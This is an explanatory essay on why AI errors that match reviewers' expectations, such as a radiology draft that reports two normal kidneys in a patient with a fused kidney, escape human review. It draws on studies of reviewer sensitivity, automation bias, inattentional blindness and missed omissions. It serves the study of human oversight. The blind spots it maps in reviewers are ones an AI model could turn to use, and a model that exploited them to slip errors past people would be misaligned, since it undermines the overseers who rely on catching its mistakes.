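# Why AI errors that match expectations escape human reviewers

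## Errors that look right, and the ways a reviewer can miss them

Human review is the usual safeguard on AI output where mistakes could have serious consequences. A radiologist reads the software's draft report before signing it, and a programmer reads a proposed change before merging it. This safeguard depends on the reviewer recognising errors. Reviewers tend to look twice at a strange result, but they may only glance at one that resembles the last fifty correct results, and a mistake in it then has a good chance of getting through.

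Two AI systems might each draft a report on an abdominal CT scan of a man with a horseshoe kidney, which about 1 person in 500 has. In this condition, the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends. One draft contains the usual sentence about two kidneys of normal size and position. The other describes the fused kidney correctly but adds that the uterus appears normal. Both mistakes have real counterparts. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) showed 25 AI models images of rare anatomy, and the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of the cases where the patient had a single fused one. *RadCoT*, a paper on detecting mistakes in radiology reports, uses the uterus as a striking example of text about a structure that is not there.

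The kidney sentence is an expectation-matching error, or "plausible error", which is a wrong AI output that looks the way the reviewer expects a correct one to look. The uterus sentence is an odd error, a wrong AI output whose form or content signals that something is wrong. A reviewer can tell that the uterus draft has a problem without opening the scan, because the patient's sex is in the record. The kidney draft contains no such clue, since the same sentence would be right for nearly every other patient that week.

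Invented organs can look plausible and missed abnormalities can look odd, so errors can't be sorted into the two groups by type. *Merlin* (2024) includes a report generated by Merlin, an AI model that reads CT scans, that attributes a slightly wide bile duct partly to the earlier removal of the patient's gallbladder. A few words later, the report describes the gallbladder as normal. At least one of those statements is wrong, but "gallbladder: appears normal" is an unremarkable phrase in a CT report, so only a reader who compares the two statements will notice the error.

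What counts as expected also depends on what the reviewer knows. A normal uterus is an ordinary finding to a reviewer who has not checked the patient's sex. Google's 2024 paper on its medical model Med-Gemini included a model output diagnosing an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia", a part of the brain that does not exist. The name runs together the basal ganglia, which help control movement, and the basilar artery. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but the phrase was still published. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, spotted it. Google called it a misspelling, though some of the doctors whom The Verge interviewed thought it was more serious. The phrase sounded like anatomy to most of the people who read it, but it looked plainly wrong to a specialist.

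### Why AI models produce plausible errors

In its corrected caption, Google attributed the error to the training data, where "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal". Training may also explain plausible errors more generally. A language model learns largely by predicting text, and each adjustment raises the probability of the words that actually came next. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, point out that this objective rewards coherence and plausibility over truth. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, notes that a model can therefore write down a measurement, or a comparison with an earlier scan, that nobody ever made. Later stages of training also reward correct answers, which should leave fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason for the remaining ones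 to look less plausible.

Vision-language models can also make errors that match expectations. They join a language model to a component that encodes pictures, and the language model can answer from common word patterns instead of the picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a beach where women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may answer "volleyball", because that word usually completes the sentence.

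Fang and colleagues collected examples where a model kept the wrong word suggested by the text even when it had the picture, and then asked it simpler questions. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, correctly confirmed the true activity 93% of the time but rejected the false alternative (are the women playing volleyball?) only 16% of the time. The visual evidence had reached the model, but the phrase had more influence on its answer.

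A prior-driven error occurs when a model reports what is usual in its training data instead of what the input shows. The term describes the cause of an error, while "expectation-matching" describes how the error looks to a reviewer. An error is often both, but not always. A measurement with two digits swapped may look ordinary without reflecting any tendency of the model, and "basilar ganglia" apparently did reflect such a tendency but still looked odd to a neurologist.

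In the extreme case, there is no image at all. For *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that a message had one image attached, attached nothing, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, from skin moles to brain scans. *Hearsay* (2026), a follow-up, cites rates above 60% for leading models describing a missing image without acknowledging that it is missing. A fluent description of an image is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

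With real images, much of the evidence shows models erring towards the usual answer. In the test by Mayer and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on rare variants, and between 41% and 95% of the errors, depending on the model, were the textbook answer. Shown a hand with more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and found that they invented common findings, such as fluid around the lung, while missing 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs, both rare in the set. They interpret this as frequency bias from training. A plausible error can therefore also be a false report of disease. Five of the six models regularly reported disease on healthy chests, usually of a kind that a chest X-ray might well show.

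Kale and Bajwa (2026) give the clearest example in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They asked five open models whether each of 864 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and half of them did. Two models answered "no" every time and fluently described well-expanded lungs. Each was right 432 times and wrong 432 times, and a reader could not tell from the wording which answers were wrong. The cause is less clear than in the beach example. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could detect the collapsed lung even when the answers never mentioned it, and Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weak internal representation and partly to suppression at the output.

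Most of these figures come from small models or from models at least a year old. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports strong perception across the current leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the 96% is not a reliable estimate for them. The figures are relevant here because they show the direction of the errors.

Errors in that direction are hard for reviewers to catch because reviewers and models learned from much the same world. Mayer and colleagues gave their questions to three medical students, who did far better than any model, with 83% correct on the rare anatomy. But even without an AI answer to mislead them, the students gave the textbook answer on 11.7% of those questions, which made up about two thirds of their mistakes there. When a reviewer shares a model's expectation, the reviewer is weakest on the cases where the model most needs checking.

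### Three ways a review fails

Three reviewers might sign the draft that wrongly reports two normal kidneys, each after missing the error in a different way. The first never opens the scan. The second scrolls through it without noticing the band of tissue that joins the kidneys. The third notices the band and wonders about it but signs anyway, perhaps taking it for a loop of bowel, or perhaps deferring to software that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

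This division of misses follows an old one from radiology. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* recounts how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the misses by how the clinicians had looked at the nodule. In a search error, the clinician never looked directly at it. In a recognition error, the clinician looked at it only briefly. In a decision error, the clinician kept looking at it or came back to it, but still did not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the line between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds, and reports that misses in early work by Kundel and Nodine were about 30% search, 25% recognition and 45% decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the traditional view as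 a split into roughly equal thirds.

The exact split between recognition and decision errors deserves little weight. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* argues that a single time limit cannot separate failing to recognise an abnormality from recognising and dismissing it, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. This objection does not affect the boundary with search errors, which depends only on whether the eyes reached the nodule. Kundel's clinicians also had no AI draft to defer to, so their decision errors were their own misjudgments. A reviewer of AI output can make the same misjudgments and can also err by deferring to the AI.

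Reviewers can stop examining the evidence because the software is usually right, not because they are lazy. Maulin Shah, a senior physician at the hospital group Providence, described to The Verge how software correctly turns a doctor's shorthand into plain instructions for patients so many times that the doctor stops reading the patient's version. A careful reviewer can also read the wrong part of the output. In one condition tested for *Hearsay*, 66% of the diagnoses invented by Anthropic's Claude came with prose that acknowledged the missing image, but the separate diagnosis field still contained a diagnosis. A reviewer who audited only the prose would miss these errors.

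Each failure needs a different remedy. The reviewer who never opened the scan needs time and a procedure that makes opening it routine. The reviewer who scrolled past the band did look at the scan, so being told to look would not help. A different way of looking might help, or a second check that does not rely on general appearance. The reviewer who saw the band and signed had the necessary information but lacked a reason to trust it over the draft, such as an independent reading written down beforehand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a related distinction between whether overseers have access to the relevant cues and whether they can detect them.

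### Measuring a reviewer

A count of the errors a reviewer catches mixes two things that signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling an output wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people checking AI.

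Suppose two reviewers each see 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. Ana flags 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, while Ben flags 50 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. Ana catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and the two have almost the same sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The standard formula for sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs flagged, F is the share of right outputs flagged, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Ana scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and Ben scores 0 + 1.64 = 1.64. Their criteria, given by c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], are 0 for Ana and 0.82 for Ben, which means Ben needs more evidence before he flags an output. Telling Ben to be more suspicious would lead him to catch more errors and raise more false alarms, as Ana does, but would not improve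 his ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to accept AI advice. It finds that they do best without leaning towards acceptance or rejection when they and the machine are about equally accurate, but that leaning towards acceptance is better when the machine is more accurate.

A criterion can also shift without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered the criterion, so people needed less evidence before accepting a theme, but sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift. The participants were members of the public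 solving word puzzles, so we can infer little about radiologists from the size of the shift.

Two simpler measures are usually enough to compare ways of organising review. The catch rate is the share of AI errors that a reviewer both detects and corrects. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review. The escape rate depends on the model as well as the reviewer because, at the same catch rate, halving the model's errors halves the escape rate.

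An invented population of 1,000 AI outputs makes the arithmetic concrete. The numbers are round ones, chosen for convenience, and estimate no real system.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Looks typical | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

With no review, 40 of the 1,000 outputs (4%) are wrong. If a reviewer thoroughly investigates every odd-looking output, corrects whatever is wrong, and passes everything that looks typical, 20 of the 40 errors are corrected. The catch rate is 50%, and the escape rate falls to 2%. The 20 errors that escape all match expectations. Greater suspicion alone would do little to catch them if the reviewer judges by appearance, because they look just like the 930 correct outputs in the typical group. Objecting to a random tenth of that group would hit about 2 errors and 93 correct outputs. To do better than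 that, the reviewer has to go back to the scan.

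## Do reviewers catch plausible errors less often?

In the invented table of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer catches every odd error and no plausible one. Real reviewers miss some odd errors and catch some plausible ones, so only experiments can show whether plausible errors escape more often, and by how much.

A clean test would give the same reviewers plausible and implausible errors that are equally serious, and count how many of each they catch. It would also vary how plausible an error looks without changing how hard the evidence is to see. The two CT drafts about the man with the horseshoe kidney would not meet these conditions. The kidney sentence might mislead a surgeon but the uterus sentence hardly would, and a band of tissue on a scan is harder to see than the patient's sex in the record.

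A real fault in medical software suggests a better experimental design. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial scribes, two of which produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. An experimenter could show reviewers such a note with or without the word "telephone" in its heading, and give them the same transcript to check it against. The false sentence, its seriousness and the evidence against it would be identical in both versions. If plausibility matters, reviewers should catch the error less often when the heading omits "telephone". The experimenter would also need to include some correct notes to count false alarms.

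Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions. None with computer code or medical images seems to meet them all, and the closest one with text meets only some. Researchers have often varied something else. In several of the earlier experiments on AI errors that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates, they changed the warning users saw, a description of the AI's typical failures, or the chatbot's politeness.

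### Subtle and blatant errors in text

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest direct test. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one correct, one with subtle fabrications and one with blatant fabrications. In one set, a colour was white in the correct answer, a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version, and neon green, kept secret by the world's space agencies, in the blatant version. Each of 419 online participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind in random order, and never saw two versions of the same answer. The researchers counted an error as detected if the participant rated the answer "somewhat" or "completely" inaccurate. Participants detected 29% of the subtle errors and 53% of the blatant ones.

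A shift in the criterion can't explain this gap. Participants rated all the answers in one shuffled sequence, so the false-alarm rate F is the same for both kinds of error and drops out when we subtract one sensitivity from the other:

d′(blatant) − d′(subtle) = Z(0.529) − Z(0.286) = 0.07 + 0.57 = 0.64

People were better at telling blatant errors from correct answers, by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. The figure is approximate because it pools all the participants.

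About half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. That group detected errors more often (32% against 25% for subtle errors, and 57% against 48% for blatant ones) and rated correct answers almost the same as the other group did. The warning therefore seems to have helped people tell wrong answers from correct ones, but they still caught subtle errors less often than blatant ones.

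The main weakness is that the subtle answers were also less wrong. Pale violet is closer to white than neon green is, and some participants may have noticed the difference and forgiven it. Nahar and colleagues also designed the subtle fabrications so that readers would not identify them instantly, so it is less surprising that readers often failed to. Participants rated the answers without a source document beside them, so they most resemble a reviewer who never opens the scan. When asked afterwards why they had judged content to be false, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense, all of which a reader can look for without consulting a source.

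Chatbot users describe something similar. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had encountered fabricated answers named poor content quality as the main sign. Such surveys can only collect errors that people noticed. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Oliveira and colleagues observed evaluators over three rounds of judging AI answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, so they accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. This fits the experiment but doesn't show how many more plausible errors got through.

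### What odd mistakes do to opinions of the AI

An odd error might also lead people to check later outputs more carefully, if it lowers their opinion of the software. A plausible error that they forgive or never notice gives them less reason to do so.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, reports three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. Participants viewed sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Each image had red highlights on everyone a simulated AI had supposedly detected, and the unmarked original appeared beside it. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Only the first experiment compared plausible with implausible misses. A failure to highlight someone counted as plausible if the person was small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and implausible if the person was in plain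 sight.

The average rating was 95.0 when the AI missed nobody. It was about 29 points lower (66.2) for plausible misses, where the person was hard to see, and about 12 points lower still (53.9) for implausible misses, where the person was obvious.

These ratings of the AI don't measure whether participants detected its errors. A participant could give a high rating after seeing a miss and excusing it, or after overlooking it. Müller considered all the mistakes easy to notice. If so, the extra 12 points measure how harshly people judged mistakes they had already seen. The misses were also "plausible" in a different sense, because the people the AI missed were hard to see. This design therefore ties plausibility to perceptual difficulty, and a clean test has to separate the two.

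The 12-point gap is uncertain even as a measure of opinion. People in plain sight tended to be closer to the train and so in more danger, and danger had a large effect on the ratings. For plausible misses, the average rating fell from 82 when the missed person was far away and clear of the train's path to 36 when they were on the track just ahead. This happened even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger. Timing may also have mattered, because in a plausible miss the AI was often just late to detect someone, while in an implausible miss it often lost someone it had already detected. The gap was also only 5.5 points when Müller averaged participants' ratings of the individual images, rather than having them judge a whole sequence.

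*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether surprising mistakes change what people do. In it, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

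More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error made little difference. People bid 23 cents after seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger effect, partly because two earlier studies had found that people judge a system less accurate after it fails at something easy.

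Surprising errors may still affect spending despite this result. The standard error of the difference was about a cent, so the true difference could be two or three cents, which is about how much two additional errors reduced spending. Participants' general expectations of AI performance did fall more after failures on simple diagrams (p = 0.036, in what appears to be a one-sided test). Perhaps odd errors affect opinions more than they affect spending. Neither experiment measured whether people who had seen an odd error went on to check later outputs more carefully.

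### Planted errors in expert review

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) counted how many errors reviewers caught. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their ratings. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave 26 usable planted errors. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered any scores.

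The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. For the pooled experts, the formulas from the previous section give a sensitivity of d′ = Z(0.44) − Z(0.10) = 1.13 and a criterion of 0.72. The experts needed nearly as much evidence before disagreeing as Ben, the cautious reviewer in the earlier example, but were less able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

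The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those that were three off and 55% of those that were four off. A slightly wrong score looks more like a normal score, so we would expect this pattern if plausible errors escape more often. But a slightly wrong score is also a less serious mistake, and the experts may have felt it wasn't worth disputing. Nahar's experiment has the same problem.

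Experts also caught 51% of the false positives, in which the planted score was too generous, but 40% of the false negatives, in which it was too harsh. This fits slightly poorly with the idea that expected errors escape. The unaltered AI already scored somewhat generously, especially on what the videos looked like, so overly generous scores were more typical of it. If the experts had noticed this tendency, we might expect them to miss the false positives more often. However, there were only nine errors of one kind and 17 of the other, so the difference could easily come from the particular items.

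The 44% may also be higher than reviewers would manage in practice, because Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an unplanted mistake of the kind this leaves out. The narrator said that DNA is copied during prophase I, but cells copy it earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and the AI judge flagged the problem. The mistake was in the video rather than in an AI's output, but it is relevant here because it sounded like a normal part of a biology lesson.

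Experts usually kept their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. They had disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, so they must have kept their own rating in at least half of those cases.

That was often the right response, since an expert who has already given a sound score should reject a bad one from the AI and keep their own. But nobody had to correct the AI's score, so the 44% measures how often experts detected errors, not how often they corrected them. The difference matters in workplaces where the AI's draft goes out unless someone edits it, because a reviewer who disagrees but changes nothing lets the error through.

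### When the error is something missing

Omissions seem to be the extreme case of a plausible error. A note that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy can read just like the note of a patient without the allergy. Fox and colleagues point out that an omission leaves no text to point at. Omissions are also common, making up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the three published audits of ambient scribes that they cite.

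The rest of a note can still reveal an omission. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact from a note completely, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An attentive reader may notice an omission if the note's conclusion refers to a finding that the examination section doesn't mention. Readers may also notice when an item they expect is missing, such as any mention of the lungs in a chest X-ray report.

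A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues provides some evidence on how often doctors catch omissions. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reported that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, so only 25% to 35% succeeded. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

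Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. That is surprising if omissions are the hardest errors to see. The physicians may have already had an idea of what a good reply should include, such as advice to come in urgently, and so noticed when it was missing. Or the false statements may have been just as plausible as the omissions. Four drafts are too few to tell which explanation is right. AI checkers, by contrast, seem to be much worse at catching omissions than false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

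Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. If 13 to 15 failed to fix a given error, at least four of them edited the draft and still left the error in it. A reviewer can improve a draft's tone without checking the part that is wrong.

Reviewers do better when finding omissions is the whole task, but they still miss many. In a small trial reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source documents and highlighted important content that was missing. Without assistance, they found 50% of the true omissions and spent more than 11 minutes on each review. The documents and doctors were different from those in the message study, so the instructions can't be credited with the whole improvement over its 25% to 35%. A clinician in ordinary practice is unlikely to have 11 minutes for each summary or to look only for omissions.

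### How far the evidence reaches

When lay readers judge text without a source to check against, the direct evidence favours the claim that they catch plausible errors less often. They missed subtle errors much more often than blatant ones, although the difference in seriousness probably explains some of the gap. Experts reviewing AI scores showed a similar pattern, but differences in seriousness again complicate the comparison. The omission results support the claim less clearly, and they suggest that reviewers can catch an error more easily when they already know what should be on the page.

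For medical images and code, the claim still rests largely on inference. Studies of radiologists' eye movements, experiments on unexpected or rare objects, and studies of people working with automated systems give reasons to expect plausible errors to escape more often there too. But much of that research involved no AI draft, and it doesn't show how large the difference would be for a radiologist who can see both the draft and the scan.

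## Looking at an abnormality without seeing it

A radiologist can open the scan of the man with the horseshoe kidney, scroll past the band of tissue that joins his kidneys, and still sign the AI draft that describes two normal kidneys. The band may be on the screen for several seconds, and the radiologist may look directly at it. Psychologists were studying such misses long before radiologists had AI drafts to check.

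### A quick impression, then a search

Radiologists can sense that something is wrong with an image before they move their eyes, even when they can't tell where. In experiments that *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reviews, Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, and the radiologists classified about 70% correctly. In later experiments, radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when they had to mark the most suspicious spot. They could tell normal from abnormal even when the mammogram showed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one.

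Viewers have to search for an abnormality because people see fine detail only near where they are looking. For faint lung nodules, Kundel and colleagues put the radius of the useful area at 3.5 degrees, or a circle about 7 centimetres across on a screen 60 centimetres away. Viewers don't take in everything within that area either. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) estimate that someone looking for a T among Ls can identify at most 8 to 12 of the roughly 17 letters in the useful area before their eyes move on after about a quarter of a second.

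Readers have to be selective about where they look, and experts are more selective than beginners. In one CT study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules.

According to Wolfe and colleagues, expectation affects every stage of this process. It guides attention towards things that look like the target and away from things that don't. It also raises the amount of evidence the visual system needs before it identifies something unlikely, and attention moves on if identification takes too long. People experience the most probable version of a scene, including the parts they have not examined, so they rarely feel that they have missed anything.

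People are also poor judges of where they have looked. In an experiment by Võ and colleagues, viewers studied a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had been. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A radiologist who sincerely says they checked the kidneys may never have looked at the part containing the abnormality.

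However, knowing that something is more common in one place apparently doesn't always draw attention there. Nodules are about 1.5 times as common in the right lung as in the left, but in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a glimpse of a normal chest X-ray did not draw radiologists' attention to the right. A glimpse of an X-ray with a nodule did draw their attention to the nodule's side, even though the nodule was irrelevant to their task.

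### The gorilla in the lung

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested how much experts can miss this way. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CT scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and visible on five consecutive slices. Viewers in control conditions detected it easily, but 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it.

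The gorilla was a reference to a well-known video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a ball game. About half of viewers who are counting passes don't notice the gorilla. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice a visible but unexpected object while paying attention to another task.

Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, according to Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. On average, those who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five slices and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla. They were probably paying attention to other things in the same area, since a nodule is small, white and round, and the gorilla was large, dark and irregular.

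Drew and colleagues gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists and all missed the gorilla. Four of the 24 radiologists had noticed it. That difference is weak evidence that expertise helps, and Hults and colleagues consider the numbers too small to settle the question. In a later online survey, 699 anaesthesiologists and residents saw a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. Only 4.9% reported it, and experience made little difference. However, the survey only asked for comments on the case, so some people may have noticed the head without mentioning it.

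In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues used a real patient's scan to answer radiologists' objection that gorillas, unlike real abnormalities, don't occur in lungs. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them residents, to mark lung nodules in a series of chest CTs. The last CT also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Afterwards, 66% said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 30% said they had not seen the swollen lymph nodes. The radiologists who missed the mass had as many years of experience as those who saw it, and were about as good at finding nodules.

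Williams and colleagues then showed the scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities on a list were present. The list included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one radiologist (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes, so the mass was easy to see for a radiologist who had a reason to look for it. This second group had a large advantage, because the list named the answer. The first group's figures are also a little uncertain, because a radiologist who noticed one of the two abnormalities might then have looked harder for others, or might have stopped looking, which is known as satisfaction of search.

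### Odd and ordinary sentences in a report

Similar misses occur in text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained a stray sentence. For 46 of the physicians, it said that the pupils were equal, round and reactive to light, a routine bedside finding that a scan cannot show. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* about not blinking.

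Ten of the 46 physicians (22%) pointed out the sentence about pupils, and 33 of the 44 (75%) pointed out the one about television. No AI was involved, but this comes close to comparing a plausible error with an odd one. The two sentences appeared in the same place in the same report, and neither would have affected the patient's care, so a difference in seriousness can't explain the gap, as it might in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. But nobody asked the physicians directly whether they had noticed anything out of place, so some may have seen the normal eye examination and thought it wasn't worth writing down.

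Most physicians caught the television line, but most radiologists missed the gorilla, though both were equally out of place. One likely reason is that people read a short report from beginning to end but search only part of a scan. An odd detail helps only if the reviewer takes it in, and in an AI draft it is usually in the text, which the reviewer has to read anyway.

### How long the eyes rest on what they miss

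Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it. They classed a miss as a recognition error if the look lasted less than 600 milliseconds and as a decision error if it lasted longer. The average look at the gorilla lasted 329 milliseconds, which puts it among the recognition errors, in which the viewer looks at something but moves on without identifying it.

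Ordinary missed nodules often get much longer looks than the gorilla did. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a 2021 review, reports that radiologists looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed on chest X-rays. They spent an average of 3.1 seconds on the missed nodules they looked at, nine times as long as on the gorilla. Many of these radiologists had presumably noticed something and decided it was harmless. The gorilla study is therefore a poor guide to how radiologists usually miss nodules on X-rays, although it may be a better guide to how they miss things they aren't looking for.

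The mix of search, recognition and decision errors changes with the type of image. When reading a CT scan of the lungs, some radiologists keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the slices, while others scroll slowly and look around each slice. The same review puts search errors at 30% for the first group and 60% for the second. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports almost no search errors when readers watched a virtual flight through the colon, where most misses were recognition errors. Making sure the reader looks everywhere would help little in the colon task but could help a reader who leaves much of the lung unexamined.

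### Drivers who looked but failed to see

Road-safety researchers use the term "looked-but-failed-to-see errors" for misses in which the viewer's eyes rested on the target but the viewer did not report it. The term comes from drivers who hit a motorcyclist or pedestrian and say afterward that they looked in that direction and saw nobody. Wolfe and colleagues report that drivers are less likely to see cyclists and motorcyclists where they don't expect them, and may be more likely to see them where they are common.

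Drivers can miss danger even when they are looking for it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs taken from inside a car, each for 1.5 seconds, and judged whether the road was safe. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing close to it.

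People who miss an abnormality may sometimes have partly seen it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) found in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* that people who say they noticed nothing unusual can still guess better than chance whether the unexpected object was on the left or right, or whether it was red or blue. They had picked up some information but wanted more evidence before reporting it. In signal detection terms, their misses came from both a conservative criterion and reduced sensitivity.

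Drivers may also forget what they saw. In a simulator study that Nartker and colleagues cite, drivers at a junction sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at, and did so more often when they had made more head movements since. A radiologist could likewise glance at an odd band of tissue and forget it while reading a page of fluent draft before deciding whether to sign. Writing the observation down at once would help with forgetting, but not if the radiologist never recognised the band.

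### Is a missed AI error like a missed gorilla?

Missing the gorilla differs from missing an AI error in one important respect, because the gorilla had nothing to do with finding nodules, whereas a reviewer's task is to find errors. Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for missing objects that are entirely unexpected and that people don't need to detect to do their task. By that definition, a reviewer who misses an AI error after being told that the AI makes mistakes isn't experiencing inattentional blindness. The 83% miss rate for the gorilla therefore doesn't estimate how often reviewers miss AI errors. When Williams and colleagues named the breast mass in their instructions, the miss rate fell from 66% to 3%, which shows how much instructions can matter.

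Nobody tells a reviewer which error to look for, so the reviewer has to search for a whole category, and people often miss things when they search that way. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for three specific pictures, such as a particular shoe, and for anything from three categories, such as animals or fruit. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the category targets, though these were in plain view. When the specific pictures were much more common, people missed the category targets seven times as often as the specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues think that recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a particular shoe, and that people who get used to recognising targets quickly move on too soon.

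A reviewer checking for anything wrong with a report is searching for a much broader category than fruit. Errors are also usually rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect). If the explanation is right, a reviewer used to confirming correct sentences quickly may spend too little time on the band of tissue. No experiment seems to have tested this with AI drafts.

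The effect of a narrow task probably also carries over to reviewing AI drafts, because a draft gives the reviewer a list of things to confirm. A radiologist who reads "two kidneys of normal size and position" may look for a left and a right kidney on the scan, find both, and never ask whether they are joined. Reviewers may overlook a finding that the draft doesn't mention, much as radiologists overlooked the breast mass in the first experiment by Williams and colleagues.

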